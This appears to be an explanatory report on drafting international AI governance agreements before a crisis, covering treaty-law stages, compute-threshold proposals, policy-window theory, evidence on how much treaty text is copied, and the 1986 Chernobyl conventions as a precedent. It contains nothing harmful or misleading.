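# Preparing AI agreements in advance of a crisis

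## What it means to prepare an agreement before a crisis

Preparing an AI agreement in advance means writing some or all of an international agreement on advanced AI before governments are willing to accept it, so that the text and the means of carrying it out are ready if they change their minds. Supporters usually expect that to happen after a shock, such as a visible disaster that AI caused or made worse. Officials in arms control, finance and environmental diplomacy have long kept drafts in reserve in the same way.

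*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), published in March by Chatham House, a policy institute in London, makes the clearest recent case for preparing agreements before a crisis. It argues that AI diplomacy is deadlocked and that a crisis may break the deadlock. Such a "focusing event" could open a policy window, a short period in which states accept rules they now refuse. Because the window closes as attention moves on, the paper recommends having "off-the-shelf" treaty frameworks ready. Wilkinson and colleagues do not wish for a crisis, and they consider their approach second-best to governments and companies reaching a common solution beforehand.

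### Why agreement is out of reach now

Wilkinson and colleagues give four reasons for the deadlock. First, the United States and China both treat AI as a source of national advantage. The United States gains little from a treaty because it can already regulate its own companies, and China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. Second, international bodies lack powers of enforcement, and the UN's practice of deciding by consensus tends to weaken texts until every member will accept them. Third, private companies hold most of the knowledge and money. Britain committed £100 million over two years to its AI Safety Institute, which the paper estimates is less than the major labs spend in a week. Fourth, governments increasingly disagree about basic facts, which makes it hard to agree on the size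 of a risk or, later, on whether somebody has cheated.

A shock might not remove all of these obstacles. It could give Washington and Beijing stronger reasons to act, but it would do less to build trust in evidence, as Wilkinson and colleagues concede when they treat COVID-19 as a crisis that left few lasting international mechanisms. *Treaty-Following AI*, a law article about AI agents designed to obey treaties, similarly argues that parties who begin talks in good faith after an AI crisis would still have to settle how much intrusive monitoring to allow, how to enforce promises to share AI's benefits, and what to do about loopholes that AI agents might exploit. If a crisis creates political will but leaves these technical disputes unresolved, early work can help most by addressing them, and a draft that skips them will be of little use.

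The likely parties to an agreement are the United States and China, which lead the field, along with enough other states to keep development from moving elsewhere. As of early December 2026, no binding international agreement limits the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. The Council of Europe concluded a framework convention on AI in 2024, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that in September Singapore's foreign minister was still describing such a convention as an option to explore. A UN framework convention would set aims and institutions and leave specific duties to later protocols. Nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which Government.nl published in November. Neither the United States nor China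 signed it, and it has no cap on development and no ratification clause.

### The stages of a treaty

How much of a treaty can be ready before a crisis depends on who has to act at each stage. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the basic rules and defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title. Anyone may write a draft, but only someone who represents a state may adopt a text or bind the state on its behalf. Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers can do this because of the office they hold, and most other people need written authorisation.

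| Stage | What happens | Who acts | Can it happen before a crisis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Someone writes a proposed text | Anyone | Yes, without any government's consent |
| Negotiation | States bargain over duties and wording | States, sometimes with outside advice | Yes, if the main states will talk |
| Adoption | States settle the form and content of the text | The states taking part, by general consent or, at a conference, normally by a two-thirds vote | Yes, once they agree on the duties |
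| Signature | Representatives sign, usually subject to ratification | Each state | Yes, though it often binds nobody yet |
| Ratification | A state declares its consent to be bound | Each state, after any approval it needs at home | Yes, but slowly |
| Entry into force | The treaty starts to bind the states that have consented | No separate act: it follows once the treaty's conditions are met | Yes, and the main duties can still wait for a later event |

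Signing is the stage of treaty-making that most often misleads people. If a treaty requires ratification, signing it does not bind a state to its terms, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. The state must only refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and under the Vienna Convention that duty ends once the state makes clear that it will not join. If leaders signed an AI treaty a month after a disaster, this might therefore change very little about which AI models their countries' companies may train.

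The slow process of ratification gives governments time to win approval at home and pass the laws that put a treaty into effect, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*. Most multilateral treaties enter into force only after a fixed number of states have ratified them, and some also require ratification by particular kinds of state. An AI treaty could, for instance, enter into force only after both the United States and China have ratified it. This can take years. States adopted the Vienna Convention in May 1969, and it entered into force in January 1980. A companion convention of 1986, on treaties with international organisations, had still not entered into force when the guide was published in 1999.

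Some routes are quicker than waiting for ratification. States can agree that signature alone will bind them. They can exchange diplomatic notes, which governments choose for speed and sometimes to avoid the legislature, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection. They can also apply a treaty provisionally while ratification goes on, although, unless they have agreed otherwise, any state can stop applying it by giving notice that it does not intend to join. A drafter who expects to need the text in an emergency has to choose among these routes in advance, because the choice belongs in the treaty's final clauses.

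Under the law of treaties, states can complete every stage in calm times, but they lack the will to do so, and a think tank cannot supply it by drafting well. Wilkinson and colleagues propose to work around this by drafting first and leaving enforcement, burden-sharing and limits on sovereignty to a later phase of approval and entry into force. This is politically sensible but rather loose as treaty law, since states settle the wording at adoption, and entry into force only gives effect to what they wrote. Unless the text leaves those questions to a later protocol (a further treaty that adds specific duties), negotiators would have to answer them during the crisis, which a ready-made draft should spare them from doing.

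### What there is to prepare

A treaty text is the most familiar thing to prepare. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is one of the fullest for AI. The institute regards AI far beyond human ability as a threat to human survival. The researchers give the same reason as Chatham House for preparing now, which is that when world leaders do mobilise, they will need measures they can negotiate and adopt quickly.

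Like most such proposals, the one by Scher and colleagues limits training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model. Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. (The same letters often stand for operations per second, a measure of chip speed, but in these drafts they mean a total.) The proposal would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the proposed limit.

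One such limit is a training compute threshold. It is attractive partly because more compute tends to go with more capability, and partly because outsiders may be able to measure compute, which comes from physical chips with a concentrated supply chain. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes thresholds as a first filter for models that may be dangerous. Compute is only an indirect measure of what a model can do, and critics note that the link between the two is an empirical regularity that may not always hold.

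Limits in a treaty are of little use if nobody can check them, so the text needs a plan for verification, which is how each party checks that the others are keeping the agreement. Verification differs from evaluation, which tests what a model can do. Under the plan by Scher and colleagues, coalition governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and inspect how their owners use them. Because chips differ in power, the plan counts them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would not affect ordinary computers but would cover a modest company cluster.

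If each H100 performs roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training, sixteen of them would perform 8 × 10¹⁵ per second. Running continuously, they would reach 10²² FLOP, the level at which monitoring begins, in about two weeks, and 10²⁴ FLOP in about four years. Under these assumptions, an unmonitored cluster of the permitted size could break the approval rule fairly easily, but a secret run above the absolute ban would take years or many more chips.

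Preparing an agreement also involves designing institutions to carry out the checks and decide how to respond to the results. The usual candidates are the AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models. Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore, France, Canada and the EU had set up such institutes or something similar by early 2025, and Britain has since renamed its own the AI Security Institute. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to give the institutes formal duties in a crisis on top of their research. Current testing methods would limit what the institutes could achieve in that role. Scholefield and colleagues report that the British institute has said evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe.

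Some institutional preparation can be done without a new treaty, which is an advantage over preparing a treaty text. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its existing crisis arrangements to market shocks caused by AI. Creating a new body is harder. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which the President of Finland published in September 2026, 22 leaders and ministers asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Its designers would still have to settle its voting rules, budget and powers of inspection.

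The remaining possibility is a dormant agreement, which states sign now but whose main duties begin only when a stated condition is met. This report calls it a conditional agreement, and calls the condition, together with the procedure for deciding that it has been met, the trigger. Wilkinson and colleagues use "off-the-shelf" and "dormant" almost interchangeably, but there is a large legal difference between a draft and a conditional agreement. Governments are free to ignore a draft. A state that has ratified a conditional agreement has already consented to it, so if it dislikes the result, it has to withdraw or violate the agreement.

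### From a private draft to a binding treaty

Among these forms of preparation, those that take more political will before a crisis leave less to do afterwards. A private draft takes the least political will and leaves the most to do. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil wrote an early one for AI, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), and remarked on how few people had then tried to draft anything concrete. The text by Scher and colleagues is much more detailed, with article-by-article commentary and a verification plan, but it is still a private draft because no state has consented to any of it. Scher and colleagues say that the political will does not yet exist.

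The next stage of preparation is a draft that governments have taken up as their own and discussed with one another. Chatham House's example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which added hydrofluorocarbons, a family of refrigerant gases, to the treaty that protects the ozone layer. An American-led draft was ready years before there was enough political support to adopt it, and informal discussions let countries try out positions without committing to them. The example shows that a draft can still be usable after a long wait. It is weaker evidence about crises, since Wilkinson and colleagues describe a gradual alignment of governments and no sudden shock. A text that states have adopted but not ratified is a more advanced stage, and a conditional treaty already in force is the most advanced.

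Scholefield and colleagues propose something close to that far end. Under their "conditional AI safety treaty", developers above a compute threshold would face compulsory audits of their models, security and governance from the start. An international network of AI safety institutes could halt development if it judged the risks unacceptable, so an audit finding could trigger a pause before any disaster. For now this too is a private proposal. To move it along the scale, the US and Chinese governments would have to let an international network stop their own companies' work before a crisis had made the need clear. According to Chatham House, Beijing cannot currently accept even outside access to the models.

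## Why a crisis tends to adopt proposals that already exist

Writing a treaty that no government will yet sign makes sense only if governments in a crisis turn to proposals that already exist. The economist Milton Friedman gave this idea its best-known form in 1982, in a new preface to his 1962 book *Capitalism and Freedom*. He wrote that only a crisis, actual or perceived, produces real change, and that when one occurs "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". He thought writers like himself should develop alternatives to existing policies and keep them available until politicians needed them.

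In the same preface, Friedman credited experience, not books, with turning American opinion against big government. His examples included disappointment with Russia and China, Britain's economic troubles, the Vietnam War, inflation and high taxes. Barry Goldwater lost the 1964 presidential election by a wide margin, and Ronald Reagan won the 1980 election by a wide margin with what Friedman regarded as essentially the same programme. If he was right, the programme mattered only because it was still available when voters changed their minds.

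In her January 2008 article *Why The Right Loves a Disaster*, the journalist Naomi Klein quoted Friedman's preface as the frankest statement of a tactic she calls "disaster capitalism". She argues that panic lets politicians push through privatisation and weaker labour protections that voters would otherwise reject. She cites the economist Dani Rodrik, who found no significant trade reform in a developing country in the 1980s outside a serious economic crisis. That finding supports the first half of Friedman's claim, that change needs a crisis, but it is not evidence of where the content of the reforms came from.

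Klein accepts the second half as well. She points out that after the crash of 1929 the American left was "ready and waiting" with public works and union drives, and that Social Security followed. In a video that the news programme Democracy Now! broadcast in 2020, she said that Friedman was wrong about a great deal but right about this, and asked whose ideas would be lying around. Agreement between two such opponents is some evidence for the idea, although both had reason to find it attractive, since it gives writers and think tanks a large role in history.

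### From shock to decision

A disaster leads to the adoption of an old draft only after several steps, and the process can fail at any of them. A focusing event draws attention to one problem, both from the public and from leaders who had been ignoring it. Opponents then lose some of their power to block a response, because a company or ministry that could quietly stop a rule in ordinary times now risks being blamed for the next disaster. Decisions also move to a few people at the top.

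Officials in a crisis have to announce something within days or weeks, but a new scheme would need expert advice, legal checks and consultation that normally take months. The political scientist John Kingdon offered an explanation of this mismatch in a 1984 book about the US federal government. As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise it, problems, policies and politics run as three separate streams, and a policy window lets advocates bring them together. The streams move at different speeds. A problem can reach the top of the agenda overnight, but specialists spend years discussing solutions, dropping the unworkable ones and getting used to the rest. When a window opens, officials mostly have to choose among solutions that specialists have already developed.

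A proposal has a chance of being adopted in a crisis if somebody has written it down, officials or their advisers already know it, and a person with access to them argues for it. Cairney (2017) uses the term "policy entrepreneur" for a person who frames the problem, has a solution ready and exploits the moment when policymakers have a motive to act. According to a guide for evaluators from the Global Family Research Project, feasibility, cost and public appeal also affect which proposal policymakers choose. The guide adds that advocates may finish a proposal first and then wait for a suitable problem to attach it to.

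An AI agreement drafted in advance could easily fail to fit the crisis that occurs. A treaty that caps training compute, for example, would do little to help finance ministers after automated trading systems crash a market. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore want agreements drafted in modules, so that negotiators can match the sector, actors and institutions to whatever has happened. They also want states to fix the agreement's scope and function beforehand, which conflicts somewhat with this flexibility.

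Too many drafts may be a problem as well. According to a summary of Kingdon's work in the Commons Library, an online collection for campaigners, one reason policy windows close is that no single alternative emerges. Several private treaty drafts on AI already exist, with different limits and institutions, and a minister with a week to decide will not reconcile them. Kingdon was also describing one country, where a president and a congress can pick a solution and pass it. An international agreement on frontier AI needs windows to open in Washington and Beijing at about the same time, and a disaster that alarms one government might look to the other like a rival's misfortune.

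### The financial crisis, WannaCry and COVID-19

Wilkinson and colleagues name four factors that decide whether a crisis leads to effective rules. The first is framing, meaning whether people see an isolated failure or a threat to everyone. The second is whether authority becomes concentrated in actors that others accept as legitimate. The third is whether governments already have pathways for action, such as legal mandates, forums or emergency procedures. The fourth is whether enough of the main actors have an incentive to keep the reform once the fear has passed. The third factor is closest to Friedman's point. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that crises speed up the use of existing pathways but rarely create them from scratch.

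The financial crisis of 2007–08 is the best example of this. More than $2 trillion in asset value disappeared as trouble in the American mortgage market spread through the banks. Central banks and finance ministries could respond quickly because they already had legal powers and understood fairly well how a financial panic spreads. All the major economies were suffering at once, so they had similar reasons to cooperate. Afterwards governments made the G20 their main economic forum, turned the existing Financial Stability Forum into the Financial Stability Board, and agreed on stricter capital rules for banks, known as Basel III. Poorer countries had little say in any of this, although the crisis and the new rules affected them too.

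The WannaCry ransomware, which locked files and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. An independent researcher stopped the spread that evening by buying a domain name. Britain's recently founded National Cyber Security Centre had enough technical standing to coordinate the response, and the government later centralised its handling of cyber emergencies. Little changed internationally, which Wilkinson and colleagues attribute to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction or a prepared mechanism. Diplomats did reaffirm and build on norms for state behaviour in cyberspace that a UN expert group had already developed by 2015. This is a small example of a crisis reviving an older text, and perhaps the only one among the three cases.

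COVID-19 is the case in which international cooperation failed. The official death toll is more than 7 million, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19 million to 36 million. Even so, governments set restrictions separately and competed for vaccines. The World Health Assembly eventually adopted a Pandemic Agreement, but its provisions on important matters such as fair access to vaccines and lasting finance are either non-binding or missing. Wilkinson and colleagues blame disputes over the origin of the virus, the politicisation of expertise and the weakness of the World Health Organization.

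This third case should worry anyone preparing an AI agreement, because the world had partly prepared for a pandemic. The World Health Organization already had a procedure for declaring an international emergency. It used that procedure in January 2020 and issued a response plan, but governments largely bypassed the organization. They could respond the same way to a frightening AI incident if, for example, an American company and the Chinese government blamed each other and there was no testing body they both trusted.

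Wilkinson and colleagues chose the three cases for variety, with one interventionist response, one networked and one improvised, and studied them through published material and expert interviews. They do not call the result a comprehensive audit. Three chosen cases can show that the mechanism is possible and how it might work, but not how often it works. Three cases are also too few to separate the effects of four factors. The financial response had nearly all of the factors and the global pandemic response had almost none, so the difference in outcomes may be mainly due to any one of them, or to something else, such as central bankers already knowing one another.

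In 2008, governments already had institutions, emergency powers and people who understood the problem. None of the cases involved a finished treaty waiting to be adopted, so the case studies support building up institutions better than they support drafting treaties.

### How much treaty text negotiators reuse

There is better data on whether negotiators reuse wording. *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied-and-Pasted?*, a 2015 working paper by Todd Allee and Manfred Elsig, measures how common the practice is. It opens with a trade agreement that Canada and Peru signed in 2008, whose annexes on government procurement included a "Schedule of Colombia". Canada was negotiating with Colombia at about the same time, and somebody had apparently pasted the wrong text.

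Allee and Elsig used software to compare 211 English-language bilateral trade agreements, signed from 1954 to 2009, with every agreement in the set that existed when each was signed, making 22,351 comparisons. They counted a match only when at least five consecutive words were the same. To avoid distorting the result, they removed opening and closing formulas and most annexes. They also left out the longest treaties, which the software could not handle. The median agreement took 69% of its text from a single earlier treaty. Two agreements took 99%. One of these, the 2003 agreement between Albania and Moldova, closely follows Albania's agreement with Bosnia and Herzegovina. When Allee and Elsig required whole sentences to match, the average overlap fell by only about ten percentage points.

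The version that Allee and Elsig published in 2019 covers several hundred agreements. At least 100 of them take 80% or more of their content from a single existing treaty, according to the abstract, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduced. Allee and Elsig found even higher figures when they compared important substantive chapters.

Another team asked why states do this. Peacock, Milewicz and Snidal, in *Boilerplate in International Trade Agreements* (2019), assembled 348 English-language trade agreements from 1989 to 2009 and examined two kinds of clause that are not strictly about trade: labour clauses, which 135 of the agreements contained, and environmental clauses, which 107 contained. Boilerplate here means nearly identical wording in different agreements. The researchers broke each clause into every run of five consecutive words, counted the runs, and treated the counts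 for two clauses as vectors A and B. The similarity of the clauses is then

cos θ = Σ AᵢBᵢ / (√Σ Aᵢ² · √Σ Bᵢ²),

which is 0 if they share no runs and 1 if their runs are the same. Two clauses with 40 different runs each, 20 of them in common, would score 0.5. Peacock and colleagues counted any pair at or above that level as sharing boilerplate.

They then modelled statistically how such a network of agreements grows. Negotiators tended to reuse wording that was already popular, which fits the idea that they copy to save effort and to avoid surprises about how a clause will be interpreted. The researchers found no consistent sign that rich states used boilerplate to impose their preferences. Allee and Elsig, by contrast, found the most copying among weak governments that rely on templates and powerful ones that want to spread their rules. The two results may not conflict, since labour and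 environmental clauses are often vague promises that a powerful state has little reason to fight over.

The most useful finding for AI is that trade agreements are much more likely to share wording when they have a member in common. Without one, the odds of shared boilerplate were about 80% lower for labour clauses and 88% lower for environmental ones. Allee and Elsig likewise found that the heaviest copying was nearly always by a state reusing its own earlier text. Peacock and colleagues' coefficients also imply that each additional year between two agreements cut the odds of shared labour wording by about a fifth. This evidence suggests that the best source for an AI treaty is a fairly recent text that the United States or China has already signed. A think tank could therefore build its draft from clauses that those governments have accepted elsewhere.

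All of this evidence comes from ordinary negotiations, many of which lasted for years, and the copied wording came from treaties already in force, a record that an unsigned private draft lacks. Negotiators who copy when they have years will probably copy even more when they have weeks, at least for routine provisions. This is less clear for the duties that matter most in a crisis, because heads of government will read those themselves.

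The amount of copying also varies by subject. About 5% of pairs of labour clauses shared boilerplate, compared with about 1% of pairs of environmental clauses. Peacock and colleagues leave open whether copying is rarer still on emerging issues, where states have little experience and are unsure what the problem is. Frontier AI would be an extreme example of such an issue.

### Forgotten drafts and missing sponsors

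Preparation looks more successful than it is because historians remember the drafts that governments adopted, and almost nobody keeps a list of the others. Suppose that advocates write fifty drafts on fifty different problems, that crises strike on five of them, and that governments use the existing draft in four. Four of the five crisis responses then came from a prepared text, but 92% of the drafts went unused. Friedman's sentence is about how often crisis responses come from existing drafts, but a funder deciding whether to pay for another draft AI treaty needs to know how often drafts get used.

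The studies of trade agreements have the same bias, because they start with finished treaties and look for their sources, rather than starting with all the texts that negotiators might have copied and counting how many were used, even in part.

Friedman, who made this idea famous, left one of the few lists made in advance. *Capitalism and Freedom* named fourteen government activities that he thought unjustified, including price supports, tariffs and peacetime conscription. Twenty years later he reported that only conscription had ended, and that policy on many of the others had moved further from his principles. One in fourteen is a crude measure, because these were targets for abolition rather than drafted laws, and a longer period might give a different count. It is still a discouraging result for two decades that included many crises.

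Drafting can be worthwhile even if few drafts succeed, because a draft takes little effort compared with the benefit of an AI agreement that worked. This depends on how much a draft improves the odds, which the usual success stories don't show, because a powerful sponsor may have been the main reason those proposals were adopted. The Americans led work on the draft behind the Kigali Amendment. Officials inside the institutions that later had to act did much of the work on the 1986 nuclear accident conventions, the US Treasury's 2008 memo on rescuing banks and the wartime plans for the United Nations. Such people might have got something similar adopted even if they had started writing late.

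A crisis does not always lead to the adoption of proposals that already exist. Klein's article provides a counterexample from early 2008, when a recession was looming. She complained that progressives had plenty of ideas, from single-payer healthcare to a tax on currency trading, but that Democrats in the House of Representatives were failing to propose them. In an interview published by The Canadian Encyclopedia, Klein described think tanks as "idea-warmers", which is a more accurate picture than Friedman's of ideas "lying around". Somebody has to keep a proposal in front of officials for years, and start again whenever those officials change jobs.

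Having a text ready probably does help in its own right. A sponsor without a draft has to improvise or borrow one, and whoever supplies the first full version settles many details because tired negotiators will leave them unchanged. For now, though, the drafts and the potential sponsors are mostly separate. The most detailed AI treaty drafts come from private institutes without government backing, while the 22 leaders and ministers who appealed to UN members in September offered no treaty text.

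### Acting without waiting

Some of the people most worried about AI dislike the idea of planning around a crisis. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, published in TIME on 23 September, Andrea Miotti (2026) argues that governments should prohibit superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning shot. A week earlier, the AI researcher Nate Soares (2026) had called for immediate action on the warning signs in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*. Some legislators already support a ban. In *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Perrigo (2026) reported on bills in the United States and Britain that would impose one.

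Planning for a crisis could do harm by giving politicians an excuse to do nothing until one happens, if respected institutes tell them that agreement is close to impossible before then. The crisis might also be too large to learn from. Anyone who believes, as Soares does, that superhuman AI would kill everyone cannot count on negotiations after the first serious loss of control. Miotti's word "another" also implies that there have already been warning shots. If so, anyone who favors waiting for one has to explain why the next should work better.

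Wilkinson and colleagues reply that they do not recommend waiting. They expect that if the world waits without preparing, it will get rules anyway, and that those rules may be badly designed and prone to failure. Much of what they propose would be useful even without a crisis, including emergency contacts between governments and better information from companies about what their systems can do.

People campaigning for an immediate ban and people preparing agreements for a crisis have more work in common than their rhetoric suggests. A campaign for an immediate ban also needs a draft text, and Miotti co-wrote one in 2023. If the American and British bills fail, their texts will still exist and have named sponsors in each legislature, so they will be better placed than most private drafts when a crisis makes adoption possible.

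Nobody seems to have measured whether preparing for a crisis weakens the pressure to act before it. The risk is probably small when researchers draft the agreements, since they could not have used that time to pass a law. It is larger when governments draft them, because a minister can present an agreement that is not yet in force as if it were a policy. One safeguard is to include some duties that begin immediately, as Scholefield and colleagues do in their conditional treaty.

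## Two prepared plans used within months: Chernobyl in 1986 and the US bank rescue of 2008

After the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in April 1986, governments had something much closer to a finished text they could adopt than in any of the three crises in the Chatham House study. Their negotiators worked from guidelines that experts had written in the early 1980s, and governments adopted two conventions on nuclear accidents five months after the explosion. The financial crisis of 2008 is a looser example. About six months before the US Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion to rescue the banks, two of its officials began a memo on how such a rescue might work.

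### Guidelines that nobody had to follow

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy, had offered since 1959 to arrange help for member states after an accident. It also wanted neighbouring countries to make their own arrangements. According to Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions*, an expert committee drafted model agreements for this purpose, and the IAEA circulated them in 1967. European states began to sign bilateral agreements on warnings and mutual help only ten years later.

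In February 1982 the IAEA's Board of Governors asked for a new study. Experts met for five days that summer and recommended a single set of terms. States could use them as a model when negotiating agreements in calm times, or a stricken country and its helper could adopt them on the spot during an emergency. Supporters of ready-made AI drafts have almost exactly this second use in mind. The IAEA published the terms as *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (INFCIRC/310, 1984). Another group, with experts from 19 countries including the United States and the Soviet Union, then worked out when a state should warn its neighbours and what it should tell them. Its recommendations became *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (INFCIRC/321, 1985).

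The guidelines were not binding, and they failed their first serious test. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government took nearly three days to disclose the accident, although its own experts had helped write the guidance on disclosure. According to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents*, Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, was later asked what difference a treaty would have made and replied that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation."

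### From accident to treaty in five months

On 21 May the Board decided to convene government experts to urgently draft two conventions, one on warning other countries of an accident and one on helping a country that needs assistance. According to Watanabe, experts from 62 countries finished both drafts within five weeks, by mid-August. They had existing texts to work from. The IAEA's volume of negotiating records contains a working draft of each agreement alongside the two sets of guidelines. On 26 September, 153 days after the explosion, the IAEA's General Conference adopted both conventions by consensus.

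The notification convention entered into force on 27 October. This last step was quick because the treaty's final clauses, which did not come from the guidelines, required only three states to consent and let them do so by signing. Three did so on the first day, and the treaty took effect thirty days later. States that needed longer could declare that they would apply it provisionally. Norway's delegate announced that signature alone would bind her country. Denmark could also join the notification convention by signing, but its domestic law required it to ratify the assistance convention, which entered into force in February 1987.

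Letting a treaty take effect with only a few members suits a warning system, because each new member adds something even if large countries are missing. It would do little for a cap on training compute, which needs the United States and China from the start. The United States signed both nuclear conventions immediately, but subject to Senate approval.

The effect of the guidelines is hard to separate from that of the accident. Watanabe's account includes a useful comparison, a convention on protecting nuclear material from theft and sabotage. The IAEA issued technical recommendations on the subject in 1972, and states adopted the convention in 1979, but it did not enter into force until 1987, fifteen years after the recommendations. The convention also dealt with criminal law and extradition, which probably made it harder to negotiate. Even so, a prepared text evidently does not lead quickly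 to a treaty unless governments have a strong reason to hurry.

### What the negotiators changed

The negotiators kept much of the substance of the guidelines in the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) and *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), but changed several terms.

| Subject | Guidelines of 1984 and 1985 | Conventions of 1986 |
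|---|---|---|
| What to report | A release that might cross a border and could matter for radiological safety | Almost the same test, applied to a list of facilities and activities |
| Whom to warn | Neighbouring states | Any state that the release may physically affect, and the IAEA |
| Use of the information | Recipients should keep it confidential | Recipients may use it freely unless the sender gives it in confidence |
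| Planning beforehand | Shared plans, joint exercises and advance data about each plant | Contact points and IAEA help on request, with the rest left to individual states |
| Cost of help | The country that asked for help should pay, unless the two agree otherwise | The helper may offer it free, and must consider the needs of developing countries |
| Lawsuits against helpers | The country that asked for help should shield them | The same duty, but states can opt out when they join |
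| Accidents with nuclear weapons | Not mentioned | States may report them but need not |

The negotiators kept the test for a reportable accident almost unchanged. Experts had already settled this technical definition in 1984, and arguing over it could have taken weeks of the summer. But those experts had planned for countries with a neighbour's reactor near the border, and Chernobyl seriously affected Ireland, some 2,800 kilometres away. The negotiators could correct this mistake by widening the group of countries to warn, without rethinking what counted as an accident.

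Other provisions became weaker as they became binding. Experts could recommend protecting foreign helpers from lawsuits without including an opt-out, because the recommendation was only advice. The treaty let states opt out of that protection, the helpers' immunity from arrest, and the arrangements for settling disputes by arbitration. A number of states opted out of the dispute arrangements. Voluntary AI commitments will probably weaken in a similar way if they are turned into treaty duties, because a government's acceptance of a recommendation is weak evidence that it will accept the same provision as an obligation.

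The guidelines had not addressed military accidents, since their reporting procedure assumed a nuclear facility whose operator had an emergency plan, but a binding treaty had to define its scope. The lawyer Berthold Moser, in a 1989 article republished by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019), reads the convention as covering every reactor, civil or military, stationary or mobile, which would include the reactor of a nuclear submarine. But the list of covered activities leaves out nuclear weapons and weapons tests, and Article 3 permits but does not require states to report other accidents. Moser calls the omission regrettable and attributes it to the nuclear powers' refusal to let international rules apply to their weapons.

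Several governments proposed ways to close the gap, and the conference referred their proposals to the Board for later discussion. It also referred a Dutch appeal to report any accident that led to an emergency response outside the plant, even if contamination seemed unlikely to cross a border. The five nuclear powers instead promised to disclose any weapons accident that seemed likely to affect a neighbour. The promise was voluntary, so other states had roughly the same assurance about weapons accidents that they already had about reactor accidents before Chernobyl.

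An AI agreement would probably meet the same objection, since armed forces and intelligence agencies will want to use the most capable models. Drafters could prepare by writing two versions of the scope clause, one that covers military systems and a weaker one that exempts them but adds a separate pledge. Otherwise negotiators may have to improvise the exemption in the final days, when the states that want it have the most leverage.

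### What was missing in 1986

Delegates in Vienna knew that the two conventions they were adopting, on warnings and help, were easier to agree on than measures to make nuclear plants safer. Denmark's delegate said the conventions were not enough, because accidents "must be prevented by making nuclear plants safe", according to the IAEA's *Provisional Record of the Fifth Plenary Meeting* (1987). Norway's delegate said that better safety standards were even more important than the conventions. Ireland had proposed an international safety inspectorate before Chernobyl.

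Binding rules on reactor safety took nearly eight more years. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which the IAEA dates to 17 June 1994, is also a softer kind of treaty. It mixes binding duties with standards that states should work towards. The nuclear lawyer Norbert Pelzer, writing in the same OECD Nuclear Energy Agency volume as Moser, calls this type an "incentive convention". He thinks states accept no other approach in nuclear safety.

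Lack of preparation is only part of the explanation. Technical experts had been writing reactor safety standards for years, and national authorities used them as they saw fit. But there was no treaty version, and no agreement that foreigners could judge a country's reactors. Cost probably mattered too, and a finished draft would not have changed that. A duty to report accidents costs a government very little until an accident happens, but a safety standard may require expensive changes to plants already running.

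Treaties on compensating victims already existed, but Chernobyl's victims could not use them because the Soviet Union had joined neither of the two. The Paris and Vienna conventions on nuclear liability had been in force since 1968 and 1977, but had only 14 and 9 parties at the time of the accident. The Soviet Union also had no nuclear liability law of its own. Soviet officials refused to consider compensating Western countries, partly because, they said, no international mechanism existed for deciding who was liable. Experts had warned in 1968 that the lack of any link between the two treaties could cause serious problems. States linked them in 1988 and kept revising the liability rules until 2004. An AI treaty in force among the more cautious countries would be of as little use if the disaster began in a country that had not joined.

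The notification convention may not have fixed the original failure. Boris Shcherbina, who led the Soviet delegation, blamed the delay on officials who had not understood the scale of the accident or realised that contamination would cross the border. The duty to warn depends on the judgement of the government where the accident happens, so an honest but confused government could be just as late under the treaty. With AI, the warning would be delayed further if the first people to notice a problem worked for a private company and hesitated to tell their own government.

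### The Treasury's "Break the Glass" memo

Phillip Swagel was the US Treasury's assistant secretary for economic policy during the financial crisis. His account in *The Financial Crisis* (Swagel, 2009) is the main source for what follows. He admits that readers will inevitably find it defensive.

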